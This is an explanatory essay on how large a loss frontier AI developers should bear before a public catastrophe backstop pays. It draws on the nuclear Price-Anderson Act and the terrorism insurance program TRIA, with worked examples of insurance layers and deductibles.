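# How large a loss frontier AI developers should bear before a public catastrophe backstop pays

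## What a retention and an attachment point are

A public catastrophe backstop is a government's advance commitment to pay the losses from a disaster above a stated level. The United States has one for nuclear accidents and another for terrorism. It has none for artificial intelligence, though insurers and policy researchers have begun to propose one. Such a backstop would cover frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. It would depend on two dollar figures. The developer's retention is the first part of a loss, which the developer pays from its own money rather than through an insurer. The attachment point is the total loss at which the backstop starts to pay.

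Governments have tended to take on this role when private insurers would not. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gives three cases in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. Britain set up a terrorism pool, Pool Re, in 1993 after an IRA bombing campaign drove reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) out of the market. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) followed in 2002. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened between September 11 and TRIA: insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, borrowers could no longer meet the insurance terms in their bank loans, and the lack of cover grounded airlines and halted large construction projects.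 A backstop therefore serves to keep private insurers covering the losses below it, as well as to pay victims.

### The layers

A program for very large losses is a stack of layers, which insurers call a tower. Each layer covers the part of a loss between two dollar amounts and has its own payer or group of payers. Those in the lowest layer pay first, up to its limit, and then those in the next layer begin to pay.

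The developer's retention is the bottom layer of the loss. Private insurance is the next layer. For a premium paid in advance, insurers agree to cover losses above the retention, up to a limit. They cannot raise that limit indefinitely. Insurance works best when losses strike policyholders independently of one another and when the worst case has a ceiling. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies six tests of insurability, including these two. Frontier AI makes both harder to meet. According to a figure cited by Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whose remarks Leung and colleagues report, thinks insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer, but an error by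 an AI provider that spreads to many customers is much harder for them to price.

Nuclear power uses an industry layer, in which all firms share a band of loss above each firm's own cover, whichever of them caused the accident. Public money pays only for losses above this band. Firms can pay into a fund beforehand, for instance through a mutual (an insurer they own jointly), so that the money is available when an accident happens. Or they can owe retrospective premiums, which fall due only after an accident and so depend on every firm still being able to pay.

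The arithmetic is the same for every layer. Take a layer that attaches at level *A* and is *W* dollars wide. For a total loss *L*, it pays

min( max(*L* − *A*, 0), *W* ).

The layer pays nothing until the loss reaches *A*, then pays every further dollar until it has paid *W*. A public layer may have no upper limit, in which case it pays everything above *A*.

### A $30 billion loss

Suppose an AI system causes $30 billion of damage for which its developer is liable. The program has a $0.5 billion retention, $1.5 billion of private insurance, a $10 billion industry layer, and a public layer with no ceiling. These figures are hypothetical.

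| Layer | Band of total loss | Who pays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | $0 to $0.5 billion | The developer | $0.5 billion |
| Private insurance | $0.5 billion to $2 billion | The developer's insurers | $1.5 billion |
| Industry layer | $2 billion to $12 billion | All frontier developers | $10 billion |
| Public layer | Above $12 billion | The federal government | $18 billion |

The retention is $0.5 billion and the attachment point is $12 billion, 24 times as much. In a smaller accident with a loss of $8 billion, the developer and its insurers would pay the same $2 billion as before, the industry would pay the other $6 billion, and taxpayers would pay nothing because the loss is below the attachment point.

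The retention and the attachment point can change independently. If Congress doubled the retention to $1 billion and insurers still covered losses up to $2 billion, the developer would pay $0.5 billion more, the insurers would pay $0.5 billion less, and the government would still pay $18 billion. If Congress instead widened the industry layer to $20 billion, the attachment point would rise to $22 billion and the government's share would fall to $8 billion, with no change in the retention. The two figures are equal only when there is no other layer of coverage between them. Without the insurance and the industry layer, the government would start paying at $0.5 billion and would owe $29.5 billion.

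The developer also contributes to the industry layer. If five developers shared that layer equally, each would owe $2 billion, and the one responsible for the accident would pay $2.5 billion in all. The extra $2 billion is its own money, but it is not part of the retention, because the developer would owe the same sum for an accident at a competitor. The other four would together pay $8 billion for damage they did not cause. This gives developers a reason to watch one another, which Trout and colleagues see as one advantage of shared liability.

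### Deductibles and limits

Ordinary insurance has similar but not identical terms for the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears. A deductible is the amount the policyholder pays on a covered loss before the insurer's money applies. A self-insured retention is similar, but Trout and colleagues note that the policyholder usually manages that part of the claim itself, including legal defense, and that the amount does not count toward the policy limit.

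The second difference can be worth a lot of money. The limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. With a $0.5 billion self-insured retention and a $1.5 billion limit, the insurer pays up to $1.5 billion, so the cover reaches a total loss of $2 billion. If the $0.5 billion is a deductible that counts against the limit, the insurer pays at most $1 billion and the cover stops at $1.5 billion. If an industry layer begins at $2 billion, the developer would also bear the $0.5 billion gap. Limits usually apply to a whole year of claims, so an accident in March can leave nothing for another in October.

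TRIA adds another meaning with its insurer deductible, which is the amount of loss an *insurer* bears in a year before federal payments begin. It does not directly measure what the insured business pays.

Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. CSIS says each nuclear operator under Price-Anderson carries a private retention. Trout and colleagues describe the same first layer, about $500 million, as the part that traditional insurers cover, which is more exact because the Act requires insurance at that level. An AI retention of $500 million would burden a developer more than the nuclear precedent suggests, because the developer would have to pay the whole sum itself.

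### Why the size is hard to choose

A retention that is too small weakens the developer's reason to be careful. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A developer that can lose no more than $0.5 billion has the same direct financial stake in a $1 billion accident as in a $30 billion one, although it would presumably still fear for its reputation. Private insurance need not make this worse, because an insurer that can see how a developer tests and guards its models can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Free public cover has no such built-in check. Trout and colleagues call the federal terrorism program a straight subsidy and point to evidence that it has generated moral hazard.

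A retention can also be too large, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer that could raise $5 billion in a crisis faces a retention of $20 billion. Victims would collect $5 billion from it. The other $15 billion would go unpaid, and the threat of owing it would do little to make the developer more careful, since paying $5 billion would already ruin it. Lawyers and economists call a firm that cannot pay the full damages it owes "judgment-proof."

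A retention that the developer cannot pay in full also leaves a gap in coverage. If the developer's money runs out at $5 billion and the next layer does not begin until $20 billion, someone has to absorb the losses in between. The victims could bear them, or the government could start paying early. Trout and colleagues discuss a third option, residual liability, under which the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt firm cannot. If a statute sets a high retention without choosing among these options, it leaves open who bears the losses that the developer cannot pay.

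Even without a backstop, the public is still exposed to catastrophic losses. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to withhold relief after a disaster, which makes the state an insurer of last resort whether or not it has agreed to be one. On that view, an explicit backstop sets terms for a commitment the state already has. The argument is persuasive for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, but weaker for a loss of a few billion dollars, which a government could more easily leave to the courts.

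### US policy in late 2026

Most of the stack does not yet exist for AI. Specialty AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per insured, according to CSIS, so the $1.5 billion insurance layer in the example is at least thirty times the size of one such policy. OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to roughly $300 million. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Trout and colleagues believe that cover in the billions for businesses using AI agents is achievable by 2030 if insurers build shared data and standards. But they do not expect traditional insurers to supply most of the money for catastrophes that originate with frontier developers.

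Their July 2026 report, which has 37 co-authors from insurers, AI companies and research institutions, therefore sketches a tower in which private payers bear the first layers of loss and government covers the excess. They describe the report as a preliminary discussion and its proportions as illustrative. In September, CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a backstop modeled on Price-Anderson, with federal money layered above industry money. CSIS reads the July report as suggesting roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. It would have Congress introduce the scheme in stages, because nobody can calibrate it responsibly without data on AI losses.

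Not everyone accepts that a backstop is necessary. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that the backstop would then never trigger and would cost nothing. But CSIS is counting only payouts, and a backstop that never pays out can still affect how much care a developer takes.

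The Trump administration prefers ordinary liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies or take over their responsibility (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9 the president's AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents at once and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

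A liability shield cancels what the developer owes, whereas a backstop can leave the debt in place and guarantee that victims are paid. But a backstop that capped the developer's liability at a low retention would come close to what Bessent rejected. Under ordinary liability, insurers would pay $1.5 billion of the $30 billion accident, and the developer would owe the other $28.5 billion and pay until its money ran out. This assumes that a court would hold the developer liable. Eastland notes that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm, and that the customer who deploys a model shapes its behavior along with the company that built it. A retention is a share of somebody's legal debt, so this uncertainty would carry over into any backstop that Congress built on existing law.

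Congress has so far concentrated on liability and safety duties:

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
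- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. On the same day, October 7, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, as Law360 reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

None of this coverage mentions a public layer of the kind CSIS proposes. AI legislation is moving slowly in any case. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

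### Four ways to set the amounts

A fixed dollar amount, written into law, would give every developer the same known figure, much as large nuclear sites must all carry a set sum of private insurance. An amount that grows with a company's revenue, market value or computing power would give a richer developer more to lose. An amount based on modelled loss would depend on an estimate of the damage a developer's systems could plausibly do, which is how the Federal Aviation Administration sets the insurance it requires for space launches. People who want industry money exhausted first care most about the attachment point, and would keep public money out until developers had together paid all they could reasonably raise.

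## The case for a fixed dollar amount

Congress could set the developer's share of the losses from a catastrophe at a fixed dollar amount. For example, every frontier developer would bear the first $500 million, regardless of its revenue, its market value or the size of its latest model. The developer, its lenders and the people it might harm would all know its exposure before it released anything.

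A fixed dollar amount would be easy for insurers to work with. An insurer that promises to pay up to a limit has to hold capital against that limit, and it usually shares the risk with other insurers, which requires them to agree on the total. If the requirement followed a developer's market value, a policy sold in January might be too small by June. A fixed amount also lets insurers offer much the same policy to every developer.

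A fixed dollar amount is harder to manipulate than one tied to a company's revenue, valuation or computing power. A company can book revenue through an affiliate or defer it to a later year. A private company's valuation depends on its last funding round, and a measure of its computing power depends on which training runs are counted. A regulator can enforce a flat insurance requirement mainly by checking a certificate from the insurer.

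A fixed dollar amount can also take effect without loss data. An amount based on modelled loss would need that data, which CSIS finds is missing for AI. Congress was in a similar position in 1957, when the United States had almost no commercial reactors and therefore no accident record.

### The 1957 bargain

The Price-Anderson Act is the main American example of this approach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, said in a 2021 report to Congress that Congress passed the act to make sure money would be available to victims and to reassure private companies that feared enormous claims.

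The original figures still appear in the U.S. Code. A large reactor's operator had to carry $60 million of liability insurance, the federal government would pay up to $500 million for losses above that, and the law capped total liability at $560 million. Federal money made up almost nine-tenths of the total coverage. The $60 million was the amount private insurers would then sell, not an estimate of what an accident would cost. It was enough for all but the most serious accidents, but far short of the worst case.

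### How the scheme works now

The Act does not permanently fix the first sum, which is the primary layer of private insurance that pays first. For reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial reactor now operating, it requires this layer to be the "maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources."

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raises the amount of liability insurance that nuclear operators must carry after insurers offer more. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all US nuclear liability cover. When the pool offered more cover in 2016, the NRC ordered operators to match it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). The NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability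 Insurance* (2016) raised the requirement from $375 million to $450 million. The NRC's 2023 rule of the same title raised it to $500 million, and the higher limit became available in January 2024.

Inflation accounts for all of that growth. By the consumer price index, $60 million in 1957 is worth roughly $700 million today, so the current primary layer is almost 30% smaller in real terms than the original. When the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the pool had $140 million available, or about $640 million in today's money.

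The industry layer grew instead. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, the operators of all large reactors owe retrospective premiums, in equal shares per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds up the layers:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Primary layer at the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums: 95 reactors at about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
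| Total without surcharge | $15.5 billion |
| Total with a 5% surcharge on the premiums | $16.3 billion |

An operator owes no more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so the whole industry would pay at most $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to fill its layer. Victims need not wait that long, because the Act allows the NRC to ask Congress for the missing cash or, with Congress's approval, to borrow it from the Treasury. Later premiums repay the advance with interest, so the federal money is a loan within the industry layer.

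The NRC also guards against operators failing to pay. Under 10 CFR Part 140, each operator must show every year that it can pay its premiums. It can do this with a letter of credit, a surety bond, government securities in escrow, or financial statements that show enough cash flow to pay within three months. If an operator still defaults, the NRC can pay in its place, take a lien on all its property and suspend its license.

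Liability for an accident at a large reactor is capped at the total of these layers, now about $16.3 billion. Above that, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public. If a court finds that the damage may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate. Congress may then appropriate money or raise it by taxing the nuclear operators, but the Act doesn't specify an amount or a source of funds.

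Trout and colleagues describe a third layer that the government covers, and CSIS says the federal government backs the other two. For large reactors, both descriptions overstate what the Act provides. The 1957 indemnity shrinks by a dollar for every dollar of required protection above $60 million, so it disappears once protection reaches $560 million. Large reactors passed that point long ago. They now have a cap on liability and a promise that Congress will deliberate, which is closer to the "liability shield" that Bessent rejected than to a guarantee for victims.

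No US accident has tested that promise, or even the industry layer. The pool paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, roughly half of what it had available. Media reports put damages to the public from the larger accident at Fukushima above $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar US accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Damages on Fukushima's scale would therefore leave more than $42 billion for Congress to deal with.

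### Smaller reactors carry less

The $500 million requirement applies only to large reactors. The NRC sets lower amounts for the smallest reactors by power level and for mid-sized ones by a formula that includes the surrounding population. Separate rules cover federal agencies and nonprofit universities.

| Facility | Required protection | Industry layer | Federal indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor up to 10 kilowatts thermal | $1 million | No | $500 million |
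| Above 10 kilowatts, up to 1 megawatt thermal | $1.5 million | No | $500 million |
| Above 1 megawatt, up to 10 megawatts thermal (with exceptions for testing and some research reactors) | $2.5 million | No | $500 million |
| Other reactors below 100 megawatts electric | $4.5 million to $74 million, by formula | No | $486 million to $500 million |
| Reactor of 100 megawatts electric or more | $500 million per site | Yes | None |

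For reactors that fall under the formula, the required amount is

*x* = $185 × (maximum thermal power in kilowatts) × *P*,

where *P* is a population factor between 1 and 2. To find it, the operator draws a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of its thermal power in megawatts. For every township or similar census unit that touches the circle, the operator divides the population by the square of the distance from the reactor to the unit's center, counting any distance under one mile as one mile. The sum of these results determines *P*. A sum of 1,000 or less gives a factor of 1, and the factor then rises by 0.2 at each of five steps, to 2.0 for any sum above 9,000.

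Suppose a commercial reactor has 100 megawatts of thermal power, which might generate a little over 30 megawatts of electricity. Its base amount is $185 for each of its 100,000 thermal kilowatts, or $18.5 million, and its circle has a radius of 10 miles. Two townships touch the circle. One has 12,000 people and a center 2 miles away, so it contributes 12,000 ÷ 2² = 3,000. The other has 40,000 people and a center 5 miles away, so it contributes 40,000 ÷ 5² = 1,600. The sum is 4,600, which gives a factor of 1.4, and the operator must carry $25.9 million. If the smaller township were 4 miles away, the sum would fall to 2,350, the factor to 1.2, and the requirement to $22.2 million.

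The formula is a crude measure of hazard. Thermal power approximates how much radioactive material could escape, and the population factor approximates how many people it could reach. But the population factor can at most double the requirement, so a reactor beside a large city needs no more than twice the financial protection of one of the same power in a desert. The requirement is also capped at $74 million.

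Small reactors have a full federal backstop. The operator in the example covers the first $25.9 million of losses, and the government has agreed in advance to pay up to the next $500 million. In return, the government charges $30 a year per thermal megawatt, or $3,000 a year for this reactor. The fee rises with the reactor's power but doesn't depend on how safely the operator runs it. If the only possible payout were the full $500 million, the fee would cover the government's expected cost only if the chance of an accident were below 6 in a million per year.

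The different rules for small and large reactors also weaken the claim that nobody can game a fixed sum. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors in a single pool, which would produce up to 462 megawatts in total, but each reactor would produce only 77 megawatts and so fall below the 100-megawatt threshold. The plant would need no more than $74 million of insurance and would owe no retrospective premiums. A single 100-megawatt reactor would need $500 million of insurance and could owe another $158 million in retrospective premiums after an accident anywhere in the country. NuScale may well have had other reasons for choosing 77 megawatts, and the NRC has been studying higher requirements for reactors of this size. But any flat sum needs a threshold for who owes it, and the reward for staying just below that threshold grows with the sum. An AI statute would have to define a frontier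 developer and specify how to treat a company that splits its models among several subsidiaries.

For large reactors, Price-Anderson sets one sum per site for the primary layer and one per reactor for the industry layer, rather than one per company. A company with 20 large reactors could owe almost $3.2 billion in retrospective premiums after one accident, compared with $158 million for a company with one reactor. A flat sum per AI developer would be cruder than the nuclear version, because it would not grow with the number of models a developer runs or the number of people who use them.

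### How much an operator pays itself

The $500 million primary layer is insurance, which costs an operator very little. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or roughly 0.2% of the coverage. The insurers pay when an accident happens, so the operator's own share of the first $500 million can be close to zero.

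The operator starts paying its own money in the industry layer. Suppose a company with one reactor causes $15.5 billion of damage, enough to exhaust both layers before any surcharge. Its insurers pay $500 million. The company pays about $158 million, roughly 1% of the total, and the operator of every other large reactor pays the same amount per reactor. The company would also lose its plant, and the NRC separately requires it to insure at least $1.06 billion of cleanup and other costs on the site. These are reasons to be careful, but none is a retention, so Price-Anderson provides no tested figure for the amount an AI developer should bear first.

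The rules would permit a $500 million retention. An operator may cover the whole requirement with its own resources instead of a policy if it files three years of audited accounts and satisfies the NRC that it can pay. But insurance is available at about $1.1 million a year, so an operator has little reason to do this.

At the other extreme, the government fully indemnifies contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy, up to the Act's limit of $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. The department relies on fines rather than liability to discourage safety violations, and individual employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowing and willful violations.

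### What $500 million would mean for AI

If Congress applied the nuclear rule to AI developers and required them to buy the most insurance available on reasonable terms, the amount would be well below the nuclear figure of $500 million, since even OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million. If Congress instead required $500 million, developers might be unable to buy it.

A more workable statute would follow the NRC's rules and accept any mix of insurance and the developer's own resources. A developer with $300 million of suitable insurance would then have to show that it could pay the other $200 million itself. However, the developer's stake would shrink as insurers offered more cover. Once they were willing to sell $500 million of cover, the developer could buy all of it, and its retention would fall to zero without any change in the law. If Congress wants developers to keep a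 stake in the first losses, it must prohibit them from insuring that part.

A true $500 million retention would probably not ruin the largest companies. CSIS notes that Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its balance sheet, three times the nuclear sum. A smaller developer that had only just crossed the statutory threshold could be unable to raise $500 million. A fixed figure would also matter less to the leading companies each year as they grew.

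CSIS brought the figure into the AI debate by attributing it, along with an industry pool in the low tens of billions, to Trout and colleagues. Their paper supports this only loosely. It gives about $500 million and $13 billion as the first two layers of the *nuclear* scheme, and the $13 billion is out of date, since the retrospective premiums now total $15 billion. They use "low tens of billions" to estimate the losses private markets could absorb under strain. Since their own tower is only illustrative, it is safer to treat the two figures as CSIS's reading than as their proposal.

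Trout and colleagues suggest institutions to explore as well as an order of payment. Private insurers would help with pricing and claims. Frontier developers could own a mutual that insured them against catastrophes and policed its members' safety practices. Some of the risk could go to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. These bonds are expensive, though, and supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. In exchange for its commitment, the government could demand security measures, transparency or premium payments. It could also share summary results from classified tests of frontier models to help insurers set prices.

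CSIS likewise cares less about the precise figures than about the order of payment. It is more insistent about the trigger, and wants the statute to define in advance which failures of a foundation model count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The parties settled only in January 2024.

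Price-Anderson avoids much of this trouble because it specifies who is liable as well as for how much. Reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they must waive most of their legal defenses. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so claims go to one place. An AI statute that copied only the $500 million figure would leave developers and their customers to dispute which of them owed it.

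### Supply and hazard

The most serious objection to the nuclear method is that it bases the requirement on how much cover insurers are willing to sell, not on how much damage the activity could do. If reactors were ten times as dangerous but the pool offered the same cover, the requirement would still be $500 million. In AI, the method could even lower the requirement as evidence of danger grew. If a frightening incident led insurers to halve the cover they offered, the requirement would halve too.

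Defenders of a fixed sum can reply that an insurance requirement cannot usefully exceed the coverage insurers are willing to sell. A higher figure would either stop the activity or leave the developer to cover the difference itself, and Congress should choose between those outcomes openly. They can add that the primary layer of nuclear insurance was never meant to match the hazard. Most of the money for a severe nuclear accident comes from the industry layer, whose size depends on the number of reactors and an inflation adjustment every five years. As that layer grew, the loss required to exhaust private money rose from $60 million, or about $700 million in today's dollars, to more than $15 billion.

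Some also hope that the requirement will rise as insurers learn more about the risk. The nuclear record gives little support for that, since the primary layer of nuclear insurance is smaller in real terms than when it began almost seventy years ago. Still, the reply is a fair defense of a flat *insurance* requirement, especially for a young industry with no loss data.

Insurers' capacity is much less help in choosing a retention, because a developer does not buy its retention from anyone. Congress could set the retention at $100 million or $5 billion regardless of how much coverage insurers can offer. The practical limit would be how much the developer itself could pay.

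## The case for an amount that grows with the company

How much a developer can pay depends largely on its size. A $500 million retention would be 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but two and a half years' revenue for a start-up that takes in $200 million. Congress could avoid this mismatch by setting the retention as a percentage of revenue. At a hypothetical rate of 20% of the previous year's revenue, the large company would bear the first $10 billion of a loss and the start-up the first $40 million.

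A percentage would also adjust as a developer grew, unlike the nuclear primary layer, which has fallen behind inflation. If a developer doubled in size, its retention would double the following year without a new law. Companies would gain less by staying just under a threshold, since a slightly smaller developer would have only a slightly smaller retention.

### The deductible in TRIA

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act scales an insurer's share of losses to the insurer's size. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, and the Treasury reimburses part of their losses after a very large attack. Customers may refuse the cover, and the Act does not set its price.

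Each insurer must first absorb its insurer deductible. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), a Treasury review that the Act requires, gives the current formula:

*D* = 0.20 × *P*,

where *P* is the insurer's direct earned premium in the covered lines during the previous calendar year. Direct earned premium is what the insurer charges its own policyholders for cover that has already run, before it pays any reinsurers. The covered lines include fire, workers' compensation, aircraft and product liability insurance, but not professional liability or household policies.

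The premium base includes policies whose holders declined terrorism cover, so it measures how much commercial insurance a company sells, not how much terrorism risk it has taken on. Terrorism premiums make up only 1% to 2% of the total. The Treasury counts affiliated companies as one insurer, so a group cannot shrink its deductible by splitting into subsidiaries. An AI statute could use the same rule.

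Before the Treasury pays anything, its secretary must consult the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security and certify the event as an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. It must generally cause damage in the United States, with at least $5 million of property and casualty losses. The people behind it must have been trying to coerce the public or the government, so a disaster caused by a malfunctioning AI system would not qualify. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* cites a 2025 study by the Government Accountability Office, which said that many cyberattacks may also fail the criteria and suggested that they might need a separate program.

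Certified losses across the industry must also reach the program trigger, now $200 million in a calendar year. The Treasury then pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%. Payments stop when the year's insured losses, counting both shares, reach $100 billion. An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing above that cap, so policyholders would bear the excess unless Congress acted.

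The Treasury can recover its money through surcharges on commercial policies in the covered lines, including policies without terrorism cover. Recovery is mandatory when the industry's own payments fall below a benchmark. The benchmark is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, and for 2026 it is $58.7 billion. The Treasury must collect 140% of the federal spending that falls under the mandatory rule.

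### Two insurers after an attack

Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion of covered premium last year, and a certified attack now costs it $1 billion.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | 20% of $2 billion | $400 million |
| Loss above the deductible | $1 billion − $400 million | $600 million |
| Insurer's share of that excess | 20% of $600 million | $120 million |
| Treasury's share of that excess | 80% of $600 million | $480 million |
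| Insurer's total payment | $400 million + $120 million | $520 million |

The insurer's loss alone meets the trigger, and the insurer pays 26% of a year's covered premium. If no other insurer had losses, the industry's payments would be far below the $58.7 billion benchmark, and the Treasury would have to collect $672 million from commercial policyholders, 140% of the $480 million it had paid out. For an attack of this size, federal money works like a loan that policyholders repay with a 40% markup. The subsidy that Trout and colleagues criticize goes to insurers, who pay nothing in advance for federal coverage. Policyholders would bear most of the cost unless the attack was very large.

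Suppose a smaller insurer, with $500 million of covered premium, loses $150 million in an attack that affects no other insurer. Its deductible is $100 million, so under the percentage formula alone it would pay $110 million. But the industry's total loss is below the $200 million trigger, so the Treasury pays nothing and the insurer bears all $150 million, or 30% of its premium. That is a larger share of premium than the large insurer pays, even though the loss is much smaller.

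Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, an insurer with less than $1 billion of covered premium has a deductible below $200 million. Its losses can therefore exceed its deductible while total industry losses stay below the program's $200 million trigger, in which case the government pays nothing. An AI backstop that combined a percentage retention with a flat trigger would expose start-ups to the same gap in coverage.

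### How Congress changed the terms

Congress raised the deductible rate quickly and then stopped changing it. The 2002 Act set the rates for 2003 to 2005, and the 2005 extension set higher rates for 2006 and 2007. The extension also introduced the trigger, which a 2015 law raised by $20 million a year until it reached $200 million.

| Year of loss | Deductible, as a share of prior-year covered premium | Program trigger |
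|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | None |
| 2004 | 10% | None |
| 2005 | 15% | None |
| 2006 | 17.5% | $50 million |
| 2007 to 2015 | 20% | $100 million |
| 2016 | 20% | $120 million |
| 2017 | 20% | $140 million |
| 2018 | 20% | $160 million |
| 2019 | 20% | $180 million |
| 2020 to 2027 | 20% | $200 million |

The rate has not changed since 2007, but the deductibles have kept growing with premiums. The Treasury's three-year benchmark rose 21%, from $48.5 billion for 2024 to $58.7 billion for 2026. Insurers earned $327 billion of covered premium in 2025, which puts their combined deductibles for 2026 at about $65 billion. That is more than the insured losses from the September 11 attacks, which were about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. A repeat would probably still lead to some federal payments, because an attack on one place can push a few insurers' losses far above their deductibles while other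 insurers lose nothing.

By contrast, inflation has eroded the fixed sums in the same law. The $100 billion cap was set in 2002 and would be roughly $180 billion today if it had risen with consumer prices. The $5 million minimum for certification has not changed either.

### Price and uptake of terrorism cover

Higher deductibles did not visibly drive insurers or customers away. Treasury studies cited by the Federal Insurance Office found that the share of policies with terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% by 2006, while the deductible rate rose from 7% to 17.5%. In 2025 the share was 76%. Where insurers charge separately for the cover, it cost an average of 2.3% to 2.8% of the policy's total premium between 2023 and 2025, slightly less than in 2019 to 2021. Insurers include it at no extra charge for almost a third of the market. Aon told the Treasury that property terrorism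 prices have fallen by about 80% since the program began.

These figures don't separate the effect of the deductible from other causes. In the early years, insurers were recovering from a shock, and they returned because of the federal promise even as its terms became less generous. Recent data don't cover a rate above 20%, because Congress has not set one. The Treasury saw no disruption from the changes that Congress ordered in 2015. But the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group with an interest in low deductibles, warned that a significant increase would make terrorism a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers.

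Measured by policy limits, the share of property insurance that includes terrorism cover fell from 51% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, while the share for liability insurance rose from 59% to 77%. The Treasury lacks the data to say whether the overall decline in uptake comes from the wider insurance market or from customers' choices.

The program has also never had to pay, because no certified attack has triggered it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Insurers other than those owned by their customers have earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003. Nobody has seen whether a group of them could pay 20% of their annual premium at once and stay in business.

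### Renewal

TRIA expires on December 31, 2027, and both chambers of Congress have voted to extend it through 2034. The House passed its bill 373 to 15 on June 29 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*), and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on September 28. The chambers still have to agree on a single text, and their bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Senators have also offered their bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to APPA, a trade group for public power utilities.

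The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029. Its sponsor, Mike Flood, presented this as an adjustment for inflation. The Treasury would normally have 90 days to decide on certification after announcing a review. As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would only extend the program. Neither the House bill nor the original Senate text changes the deductible rate or the trigger.

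Congress has shown little interest in moving more of the risk to insurers. Hermann reports that a House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have raised the trigger to $250 million and cut the federal share to 70%. The rate for an AI retention might be equally hard to change. If Congress wanted to start cautiously, it could schedule later increases in the first law, as it did in 2002.

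### What would replace premium

AI developers don't sell insurance, so Congress would need to base the percentage on something other than premiums. Revenue is the closest equivalent, since premiums are an insurer's revenue. The main alternatives are market value and computing power.

Premium has advantages that these other measures lack. An insurer's premium grows with the claims it has promised to pay, and state regulators require it to hold capital against those claims. A developer, by contrast, can have billions in revenue and spend all of it on chips, leaving none of it to cover losses. Insurers also already report their premiums to state regulators, and the Treasury checks its own figures against those filings.

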